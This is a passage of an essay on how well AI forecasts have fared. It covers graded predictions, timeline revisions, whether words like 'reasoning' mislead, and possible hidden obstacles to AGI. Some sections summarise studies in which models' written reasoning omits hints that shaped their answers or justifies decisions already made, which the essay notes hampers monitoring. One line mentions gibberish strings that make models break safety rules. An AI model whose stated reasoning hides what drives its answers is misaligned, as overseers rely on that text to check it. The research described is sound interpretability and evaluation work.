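Only one benchmark result fell short of the forecasts, whereas most should have if the forecasters had been carried away by enthusiasm. Their largest errors were on revenue, which they underestimated, and public concern, which they overestimated.

### Predictions that ran late

The best-known failures are statements by prominent individuals. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous website that records what it calls the "loudest" predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of eleven, and only the one about a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal had come true. It marked these four as missed:

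- In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

These misses differ greatly in size. Hinton's deadline passed five years ago, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Amodei's prediction was wrong for programmers worldwide in 2025, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the prediction came true there months late. Musk's prediction, the closest to an AGI forecast, failed outright.

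Todd judges company leaders more kindly than the Ledger does, estimating that what they said would happen within six months generally took six to 18. Both verdicts can be right, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. But taking up to three times as long as predicted matters more for longer forecasts. If AGI took one to three times as long as Hassabis forecast in October 2026, when he said two to three years, it would arrive between 2028 and 2035, though nobody knows whether delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast.

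Self-driving cars were late by much more. In 2019 Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 after spending billions of dollars on it. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so the technology works, but it spread much more slowly than the industry promised. A car that handles 99% of journeys still needs a driver, whereas an AI system that solves 99% of a benchmark's problems has nearly the best possible score.

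Brooks has tested his own scepticism by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018, and grading them every New Year since. He correctly predicted that driverless cars would spread far more slowly than their makers expected. He also predicted that people would agree on the "next big thing" after deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and he counted language models as fulfilling this, which is generous because they are themselves a product of deep learning. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that progress overall would be even slower than he had thought in 2018, which was a poor guess about language models. One of his bolder predictions, that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, is still open.

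Other doubters have judged their own forecasts wrong. In 2023 Jessica Taylor predicted that language models in 2025 would probably still fail to solve some word puzzle that was easy for people and similar to one she had written. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she grades this prediction as false and says she underestimated progress.

### How the *AI 2027* authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with enough numerical predictions to compare its pace with that of real progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made this comparison for each prediction. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed twelve months after publication would happen after about eighteen months.

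The results behind the overall figure vary widely. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

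The grade also depends on how the authors calculate it. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, but averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. An error in the authors' original graph led to two readings of METR's 80% time horizon, which was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace by one and 0.66 times by the other. Both rely on METR's tasks, and the scenario does far worse in Naam's comparison with real work.

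By July, a preliminary regrading had raised the overall pace to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of this rise may be because they dropped the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench Verified.

The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a central project by mid-2026, but they still compete. It also overestimated how well AI companies would protect themselves against intruders and how prominent AI would become in one opinion survey. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds the same pattern in a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots developing into agents, but wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks and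 AI propaganda to surge.

AI 2027 used the year its authors considered most likely, which can be earlier than the median. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Progress slower than the scenario's therefore doesn't show that they were too optimistic when they published it.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which the project defines demandingly as AI that matches top experts. The table also includes the changes they made in 2026.

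| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 (range across the authors) | Same range |

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025, partly because of new evidence, such as METR's trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down, and partly because the group found faults in its own model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than the earlier model had. A major reason was that it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point.

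Other forecasters grew more cautious at the same time. The Metaculus forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Many people had hoped that training models on mathematics and programming would also make them good at messier jobs, such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement in the new "reasoning" models seemed to come from giving them longer to work on each question, which was expensive, and companies could not keep increasing that time at the same rate. These were sensible reasons to expect slower progress in 2026, but progress sped up instead.

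In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates earlier. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised measurements and new models that stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary to automate programming from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That requirement was a judgement that no measurement could settle. By August his median for automated programming was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

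Lifland and colleagues then inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. If METR's uncertain estimate is right, some of the best-known advocates of short timelines had also underestimated how fast AI research would accelerate.

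It is reasonable to revise a forecast, but revisions ought to go both ways, because a forecaster who expects to move the date later should already have done so. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates both earlier and later. The size of the changes is more worrying. Lifland's median moved four years later in seven months, and in the following year the estimated chance of AGI before 2028 became substantial. A reader would be unwise to treat the latest date as accurate to within a year or two.

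Researchers in general have moved their forecasts earlier. Their median for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in a 2023 one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether they were responding to evidence or continuing the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Habit alone would have kept the predicted wait the same, but it fell from 45 years to 24. The exact figures deserve little trust, though, because the median was 2138 when the 2016 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task.

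### From test scores to AGI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but their errors about its use in the world have gone in both directions. Automating radiology and driving has taken longer than predicted. So has the adoption of AI agents at work, in the Ledger's judgement, although Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own similar prediction for the same year as fairly accurate. AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected. Customers can buy a useful but unreliable product and check its output themselves, whereas a robotaxi company has to make its cars reliable before it can remove the driver. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd notes that they were right.

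How well people forecast benchmarks doesn't show whose AGI forecasts are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no reliable link between short-term accuracy and people's estimates of long-term risks. One reason is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. In Epoch AI's example, Lifland treats benchmarks as a fairly good guide to AGI, and Erdil does not. Faster progress on benchmarks should shorten a forecast like Lifland's much more than one like Erdil's.

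The results weaken the argument that short timelines can be dismissed because AI forecasters always exaggerate, since many forecasters underestimated progress over the past four years. Simon and Newell's first targets took decades longer than they predicted, while many recent targets have been met early. This is evidence that forecasters understand current methods better than Simon's generation understood theirs, but it covers only a few years and mostly abilities that are easy to score.

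The apparent record also depends on which predictions reviewers choose to grade. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only failed predictions and ones that are still open, so every settled entry is wrong. It includes the "three to eight years" quotation that Minsky denied. The Ledger selects loud predictions, which favours extreme ones. Tournaments have the opposite problem. Their organisers need questions with clear answers by a fixed date, and benchmarks provide many of these, but benchmarks mostly test the skills at which AI improves fastest. There is no comparable set of questions about whether AI can manage a department or settle a dispute.

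Apart from Musk's, hardly any prominent AGI forecast of the 2020s has reached its deadline, and most will be hard to score when they do. A forecast of a 50% chance of AGI before 2028 gets the same score under a standard scoring rule whether or not AGI arrives by then, so a single median can't be refuted when its date passes. Amodei's January 2025 forecast is easier to judge because it set an outer limit of early 2028. Another test comes in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute will score a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

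## Do words like "reasoning" mislead forecasters today?

Two forecasters who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about AGI because they describe the systems differently. The same model sounds nearly ready for any job that needs reasoning if a forecaster says it "reasons", and far from ready if a forecaster calls it "autocomplete". In 1976, as the hopes of the 1960s were fading, Drew McDermott proposed a test for words like these.

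### McDermott's renaming test

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked three habits that he thought were damaging AI's credibility. One was the wishful mnemonic. The others, as Paine (2009) describes them, were assuming that all would be well if program modules could communicate in English, and treating a list of a program's faults as if it were the improved version. McDermott admitted to all three habits and expected that people in other fields had faults just as bad.

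A mnemonic here is a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for. A program runs the same way whether its main loop is called UNDERSTAND or G0034, so the name is evidence only of what the programmer hoped for. In the passage Mitchell quotes, McDermott says that a researcher who chooses UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and that the researcher is usually the one most misled.

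*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, repeats another of his examples. A program was supposed to represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind by storing a link labelled IS-A between two items, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program contains only a link from HAPPINESS to G1073. If every name were replaced, nobody could tell that the program was about happiness.

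McDermott also criticised the name of the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Shaw and Simon built. GPS compared the current state of a puzzle with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for a permitted step that would reduce it. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), it solved problems in symbolic logic and trigonometry, and its makers then proposed its design as a theory of how people solve problems in any setting. One of them also wrote in a RAND memorandum that understanding such processes was essential for more sophisticated command and control systems.

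McDermott wrote in 1976 that "GPS" had come to mean "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", but that its full name, "General Problem Solver", had caused "needless excitement". C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes his preferred name, "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which would lead few people to expect a machine that could do any human job.

From the duller name, a reader can also guess what could go wrong. The wiki mentions the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle that defeats such a program. Block C sits on block A, with block B beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A program that handles one goal at a time fails in either order. If it moves C off A and puts A on B, it must take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, it buries A under both.

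### Today's terms

Language models easily pass McDermott's original test. Their weights are unlabelled numbers, so whatever they get right about happiness does not depend on a programmer having named something HAPPINESS. The wishful names are now outside the program, in the words people use for a model's training, output and tests.

| Term | Plain description | What the term suggests as well |
|---|---|---|
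| Reasoning model | A language model trained by reinforcement learning to write intermediate text before its answer | One general skill that carries over to every subject |
| Thinking | Producing that text | Effort that matches the difficulty of the problem |
| Chain of thought | The text itself, also called a trace | A record of how the model reached its answer |
| Hallucination | A false statement, as fluent as a true one | A lapse in a system that normally perceives the facts |
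| "PhD-level" | Scores like those of people with doctorates on written questions in their subject | The ability to do those people's jobs |
| A "reading comprehension" benchmark | Questions about a set of passages | Understanding of whatever one reads |

These abilities are still impressive when described plainly. Answering a doctoral-level physics question is hard, but a doctorate also involves choosing a problem and working on it for years, which an exam doesn't test. Mitchell notes that after models beat human scores on reading benchmarks, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The human scores typically came from paid online workers, and the models could exploit statistical shortcuts in the questions.

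"Hallucination" can also mislead forecasters. The same process produces a model's true and false statements, but forecasters who think of the false ones as lapses may expect a repair to remove them soon. Forecasting a model's reliability therefore requires measured error rates.

### Is the intermediate text reasoning?

"Chain of thought" is harder to judge, because the text often looks like careful working and models do better when they write it. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop calling this text reasoning or thinking. It notes that the usual training checks only the final answer. If the answer is right, training makes the model more likely to produce the whole sequence, including any nonsense in the middle.

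The Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn attention to an "aha moment" in the output of its model R1, as if the model had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a model trained on human writing will produce phrases like "aha" and "wait a minute" whether or not they serve the purpose they serve for people. They accept that the text may sometimes make sense, but say that users can't rely on it. They suggest that it may work as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, some extra text E raises the chance of success:

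**P(correct answer, given T and E) > P(correct answer, given T alone)**

In this formula, E doesn't have to make sense to a person. Meaningless text can affect what a model does. For example, strings of gibberish can make it break its safety rules.

Their best evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each example included a maze, a log of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path. For some models, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze came with a different maze's log.

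Models trained without any logs solved 10% of new mazes. Correct logs raised this to 80%, and shuffled logs to 83%. On a second, cave-like type of maze, models trained with shuffled logs solved 89%, and those trained with correct logs solved 56%. Accuracy dipped when only some of the logs were wrong, which suggests that a consistent pattern helped more than the content did. Reinforcement learning then raised the correct-log models' score on the cave-like mazes from 56% to 89%, but the share of valid logs fell from 81% to 43%.

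These results show that irrelevant text can help a model, but they don't show that a model trained on relevant text ignores that text. On the first type of maze, when the model trained on correct logs found a correct path, the log before it was valid 98% of the time, even though one wrong entry among hundreds made a log invalid. The models also solved only mazes, although the researchers got largely similar results when they fine-tuned a larger, general-purpose model.

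In the same experiments, "thinking longer" was a poor description of what models did when they wrote longer logs. The length of a model's log correlated moderately with the maze's difficulty (0.40) for the type of maze it had trained on, but the correlation fell to 0.02 for an unfamiliar type. Kambhampati and colleagues add that a model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long logs for a grid with no maze in it, and still failed.

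### What drives the answer?

Other researchers have tested models that write in ordinary language, for example by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) traces where such an influence might travel inside a model. Suggesting that the writer of an account was in the wrong shifted two models' answers, but their text seldom acknowledged the suggestion. The influence seemed to pass partly through spaces and punctuation. In one example, the researchers replaced a model's internal values at those points, and at the question, with values from a run without the suggestion. The model's answers then moved back towards those it gave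 without the suggestion.

A model's decision sometimes comes before its written reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal values whether it would use an outside tool, in some cases before it had written a word. Altering those values reversed the choice in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the text often justified the new choice. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that the final answer usually became fixed at a single step. The text after that step might still contain hedges and rechecks, but the probability of the answer hardly changed.

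There is also good evidence that the reasoning text can affect a model's decisions. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), researchers took models that make navigation decisions and replaced their reasoning text with a plausible but wrong version. The models' decisions followed the wrong conclusion. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that much of the text was for show on easy recall questions, but that models used it on hard ones. It also found that "aha" moments tended to occur where the model's internal estimate of the answer was shifting, which is evidence that they are not just imitation.

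Whether a model's stated reasoning drives its answers also depends on the model's ability. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) altered the internal values behind a single step and checked whether the answer changed as that step implied. The more capable of two models passed this test more consistently. As tasks got harder, the weaker model's stated steps stopped driving its answers.

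So "chain of thought" is a fair name for some of this text but wishful for the rest, and a reader can't tell which is which from the wording. That is a serious problem for anyone monitoring a model by reading its text, but it matters less to a forecaster, who mainly needs to know which problems the model can solve.

### An illusion, or too much typing?

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, using puzzles that they could make steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The direct models did as well or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, but both kinds scored zero on large ones.

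*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed more output than the models could produce. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. A model that can produce the correct method could still reach its output limit before listing every move. The reply recommended accepting other kinds of answers, such as a short program that generates the moves, to separate reasoning from "typing".

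This objection is strong for the longest puzzles and for the impossible ones. It doesn't apply to failures on solvable puzzles that fit within the limits, and an employer whose work involves long, exact procedures would care about those failures whatever their cause. But the collapse was a poor guide to what AI would soon do in mathematics. The next month, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who took the word "illusion" to mean that reasoning models were near their limit would have been wrong.

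### Renaming a forecast

McDermott's test also works on forecasts. Replace the impressive word with a plain description, and see whether the conclusion still follows.

METR's trend doesn't depend on what the models are called. If Claude Opus 4.6 were named G0034, its 50% time horizon would still be about 12 hours, and the case for extending the line would be the same. Lifland and colleagues also define "superhuman AI researcher" in a way that doesn't rely on the name.

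It is also a mistake to argue that models will soon be able to do law, management and science because they can now reason and those jobs require reasoning. "Reason" here means that models write text before answering, which improves their results on problems whose answers a computer can check. Those results don't show how well models manage, which has to be measured separately. GPS's makers made a similar leap from logic puzzles to human problem-solving in general.

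In early 2025, there was hope that training on mathematics and programming would carry over to messier jobs, but that hope was disappointed. The word "reasoning" may have encouraged it by making the two kinds of work sound like one skill. But it was also reasonable to guess that some skills would carry over, and nobody can say how much the word contributed.

Most forecasts published in 2026 rely on more than labels like "reasoning." Patel's, for instance, starts from problems that AI has solved. Its doubtful step is the claim that much AI research consists of similar problems, which would be just as doubtful if the model were called something else. Labels can mislead more easily when a forecaster decides which measured ability would count as AGI. Someone who calls a system an "AI researcher" because it runs experiments well may assume it can also choose which experiments are worth running.

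The closest experimental evidence is a study of users, described by Kambhampati and colleagues, in which people saw answers they could not check. Those who also saw the intermediate text, or a summary of it, trusted both right and wrong answers more, and so accepted more wrong ones. Forecasters have better information than these users, but they also rely on impressions. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for automated programming partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though it may have been the model's work that impressed him.

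### "Autocomplete" fails the same test

Dismissive labels can mislead forecasters just as badly. "Autocomplete" correctly suggests that a language model produces its output one piece at a time and begins its training by predicting text. People who use the word often conclude that a model can only repeat familiar phrases. But producing output one piece at a time is a poor guide to how much calculation goes into each piece. A chess program also produces one move at a time, and it may calculate extensively before each one. After a language model has learned to predict text, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, including ones nobody has written before.

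"Stochastic parrot" has the same weakness when people treat it as a prediction of what models can't do. Kambhampati and colleagues object to human terms for a model's text, yet they call it "mumbling" and say that R1 will "babble". Those are human terms too, and they suggest that the text is worthless before any experiment has shown that it is.

McDermott's "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" was a better way to deflate a grand name than "it predicts the next word" is, because it described a method simple enough for readers to work out which puzzles it couldn't solve. Readers can't work out a language model's limits from "it predicts the next word." That phrase describes GPT-2, whose time horizon was two seconds, about as well as it describes Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, so it doesn't help forecasters estimate how far away AGI is.

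## Could language models face a hidden obstacle like the frame problem?

Language models may have a limit that forecasters have missed altogether, because nobody can work out a model's limits from a phrase like "it predicts the next word". Early AI forecasters missed the frame problem, which is the difficulty of telling a rule-based system what stays unchanged or is irrelevant when something happens. Simon and Newell made their ten-year predictions in 1957 and Minsky made his firmest forecast in 1967, but McCarthy and Hayes didn't name the problem until 1969.

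Demonstrations hid the frame problem because, in a world of blocks, a programmer could list everything that a move changed, so the program never had to work out what was relevant. The problem also got worse as tasks became more open-ended. Ten times as many kinds of action and ten times as many facts could require a hundred times as many rules about what stays the same. Adding rules didn't solve the problem, because they covered only the situations that somebody had already imagined.

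Language models avoid the frame problem in its original form. They have learned from text what usually happens when a drink spills, so nobody has to write a rule saying that the spill leaves the walls unchanged. A new obstacle would have a different cause but could mislead forecasters in the same way. Scores on short, well-defined tasks might rise while performance on open-ended work fell further behind. Naam believes such a gap is already widening at OpenAI and Google, though impossible requests and unfamiliar code could explain much of it. There are at least six candidates for the cause.

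### Learning on the job

New employees are slow at first and improve for months. 80,000 Hours argues that AI models improve very little after their first days in a job because they don't build up skills from experience as people do. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and 80,000 Hours saw little visible progress on it in 2025.

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but the software around it can save the model's notes and feed them back in later. Notes preserve facts better than skills, though. For example, someone who has read excellent notes on playing the violin may still be unable to play it.

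Developers could in principle keep training a model while it is in use. However, training a network on new material can damage its old abilities, and a handful of examples has little effect on a model that learned from trillions of tokens. Many customers also share one model and would want it to learn different things.

METR's timing data give an idea of how much familiarity speeds people up, since newcomers to its code took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. METR's time horizons mostly compare a model with a person in the first days of a job. If the same ratio applied everywhere, a model with a two-hour horizon against newcomers would have a horizon of only 7 to 24 minutes against experienced staff.

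That is a large handicap, but a growing time horizon could make up for it. A factor of 18 is about four doublings, or 15 months at METR's recent pace. If the system that spent three days proving the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture relied on notes, they were good enough for that task. Developers also release new models every few months and can train each one on the mistakes of the last. A job that takes people years to learn, such as running a particular hospital, would be a harder test, because much of what matters there is never written down and the next model would have no record of it.

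### Judgement when feedback is slow

The forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common argument that reinforcement learning won't give models the judgement that research needs. Feedback on research taste, the knack of choosing questions worth pursuing, takes a very long time to arrive, and even peer review often can't show how important an idea will be. According to this argument, substitutes for that feedback, such as AI judges, human ratings and simulated research worlds, won't be enough.

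Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

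The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. METR's staff design evaluations professionally, and most people's ideas might not have satisfied them either. Both results cover only models from one autumn, so they can't show how quickly judgement is improving.

The mathematical proofs of November 2026 are some evidence that models can use judgement without quick feedback, because finding a long proof requires choosing promising approaches long before a checker can confirm the result. Scientists also learn good judgement from a few dozen projects in a career, so slow feedback doesn't make it impossible to learn. Models could learn from a much larger record, the published research whose importance is now clear. But scientists learn from far fewer examples than models usually need, and published papers leave out most of the ideas that people tried and dropped.

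If people had to keep supplying the judgement, they would limit how much AI could speed up research. Suppose judgement takes a share s of the time, and AI does everything else k times as fast:

**overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)**

If judgement takes 20% of the time and AI does the rest ten times as fast, research goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, research would go only five times as fast. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that free and instant software engineering might speed up research at AI companies only modestly, because something else would soon hold it back. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. That is well below a fivefold limit, so we can't tell from it whether such a limit exists.

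Weak judgement could also persist without showing up in the scores. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of METR's update that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". According to the forum post, part of the difficulty is that large-scale tests of work without clear answers need compromises such as imperfect AI judges.

### One field at a time

In early 2025, there was hope that training models on mathematics and programming would also make them better at messier work. This hope had a good precedent. As 80,000 Hours recounts, training models to follow instructions had carried over remarkably well to almost everything users asked for. But after reasoning training, models still couldn't reliably book a flight. A senior employee at one AI company lengthened their AGI timeline as a result, because broad carry-over had been one plausible route to very fast progress.

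By January 2026, many people thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the tools built on it were getting better at working alone. 80,000 Hours argued that any improvement came from Anthropic training them specifically for that kind of work. If so, developers would be somewhat like 1960s programmers, who had to deal with each new situation separately.

But the number of training programmes grows more slowly than the number of frame rules did. Frame rules rose with the number of actions multiplied by the number of facts, whereas training programmes rise only with the number of kinds of work, and AI can help to build them. The expensive programmes are those in which a person has to do the marking. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), evaluators ran automatic tests on AI-written code but reviewed only one randomly chosen attempt per task by hand. Reinforcement learning can require scores for an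 enormous number of attempts.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a model's skill carried over from other fields or the company trained for it, because companies keep their training data secret. A sharp improvement in a field that developers had demonstrably left out of training would be strong evidence against this obstacle.

### Easy questions and hard pictures

The best models still make mistakes that a child might not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each family began with a question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four tries. That question also had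 to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to be surprising.

The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across both repeated tries and the variants. All five could solve every problem family some of the time, so the lower score reflects inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

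Occasional mistakes add up in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake 54% of the time, and 50 steps only 22%. Agents that notice and fix their mistakes do much better, which is presumably how they finish long tasks.

The scores don't measure everyday reliability, because some model had already got each question wrong. Such questions also quickly get easier for AI. The researchers chose the original questions in May and June 2026, and by November the best models were answering nearly all of them correctly. Across the 18 models, the gap between a model's best performance and its consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, and it was small for the strongest models. Ordinary progress has therefore been reducing this weakness.

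Problems with vision may be harder to fix. They accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, though that share depends partly on how many questions had pictures. Giving models longer to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

Three other tests from 2026 show more clearly what goes wrong. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures from 24 models on 522 visual tasks. In 53% of cases, the models had misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or the way it faced. In another 41%, they had failed to infer something that the picture implied but didn't show. Only 5% were failures of abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

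In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), models undercounted objects, and they missed a larger share when there were more to count. When tracing a path through an image, most lost it within one or two moves, and none completed a path exactly. When comparing two pictures, models tended to report no difference, as if they had glanced at the pictures instead of searching them. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 items (16%) on all three attempts.

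Failures that so many models share probably have a common cause, perhaps the way models process images or the similar data companies train them on. But the newest models still differ a good deal. When *HumanSightBench* added GPT-6 Astra, the model came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested.

Poor vision would delay AGI even if AGI didn't have to control robots, because office work is full of diagrams, floor plans and screens. METR's time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If both doubled every 3.6 months, work on screens would be 19 to 24 months behind software.

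### Bodies

In his 1988 book, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult's level, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has improved seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are bad at it, so it feels difficult. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

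This pattern continues. Models that can prove famous theorems lose track of a path that a child could trace with a finger, and Erdil does not expect robots to fold laundry at about human speed until 2027.

Moravec's explanation applies best to hand-written programs. Nobody can describe how they recognise a face, so nobody could write the rules. A neural network can learn from examples instead, but while the internet holds a vast amount of writing, it holds almost no record of the signals sent to people's muscles. Robots can produce examples by practising, but this is slow and risks breaking things, and simulations leave out details such as how a wet towel sticks to itself.

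Clumsy robots need not delay AGI, because AGI concerns intellectual work. They would delay it if Mitchell is right that abstract thought depends on the body, or if AI could not improve much further until companies built laboratories and chip factories faster than human workers can.

### Running out of text

The main substitute for scarce training text is practice on problems with checkable answers, which takes far more computing to learn the same amount. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that this kind of reinforcement learning might be a millionth as efficient as learning to predict the next word.

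A rough calculation shows how the figure could be so low. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens while attempting a hard problem, then learns only whether its answer was right. If it succeeds half the time, the result gives it one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the result is usually a predictable failure, so the model gains only 0.08 bits on average and must write more than a million tokens to gain one bit. By comparison, a model that learns from ordinary text gets a correction at every token.

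But a bit of information about how to finish a proof may be far more useful than a bit about a writer's choice of adjective. Progress also sped up in 2026, when reinforcement learning was already central to training. The shortage still matters most where neither text nor automatic marking is available, and slow feedback and the lack of carry-over cause problems there too.

The table applies the features of the frame problem to each candidate, with vision and reliability separated.

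| Candidate | Do demonstrations hide it? | Is it worse in open-ended work? | Does more of the same method help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Yes, they end too soon | Yes, in long jobs | It lengthens tasks but leaves the weights fixed |
| Judgement | Partly, since testing it is expensive | Yes | Unclear |
| Training that doesn't carry over | Yes, if developers show only fields they trained for | Yes | Yes, one field at a time |
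| Reliability | Yes, if the model gets one try | Yes, errors add up | Yes |
| Vision | No longer | Yes, in crowded scenes | Newer models help; longer reasoning helps little |
| Physical skill | Partly, in a tidy laboratory | Yes, in unfamiliar homes | Unclear |
| Shortage of text | No, developers can count it | Not directly | No, since text is what runs out |

Learning on the job is the closest parallel to the frame problem, but people have been discussing it for years, and forecasters can already include it in their estimates.

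### Obstacles that gave way

Many other obstacles that critics called fundamental have disappeared. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with sentences like Winograd's about the bottle and the table, in which only everyday knowledge shows what "it" refers to. By 2019 language models were answering about 90% of them correctly. Some researchers suspected that the models were exploiting patterns in the wording, but newer tests suggest that the improvement was real. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that still caught models out. Only four of its 136 families test commonsense and physical reasoning, and two test cause and effect, though there may have been other reasons for including so few.

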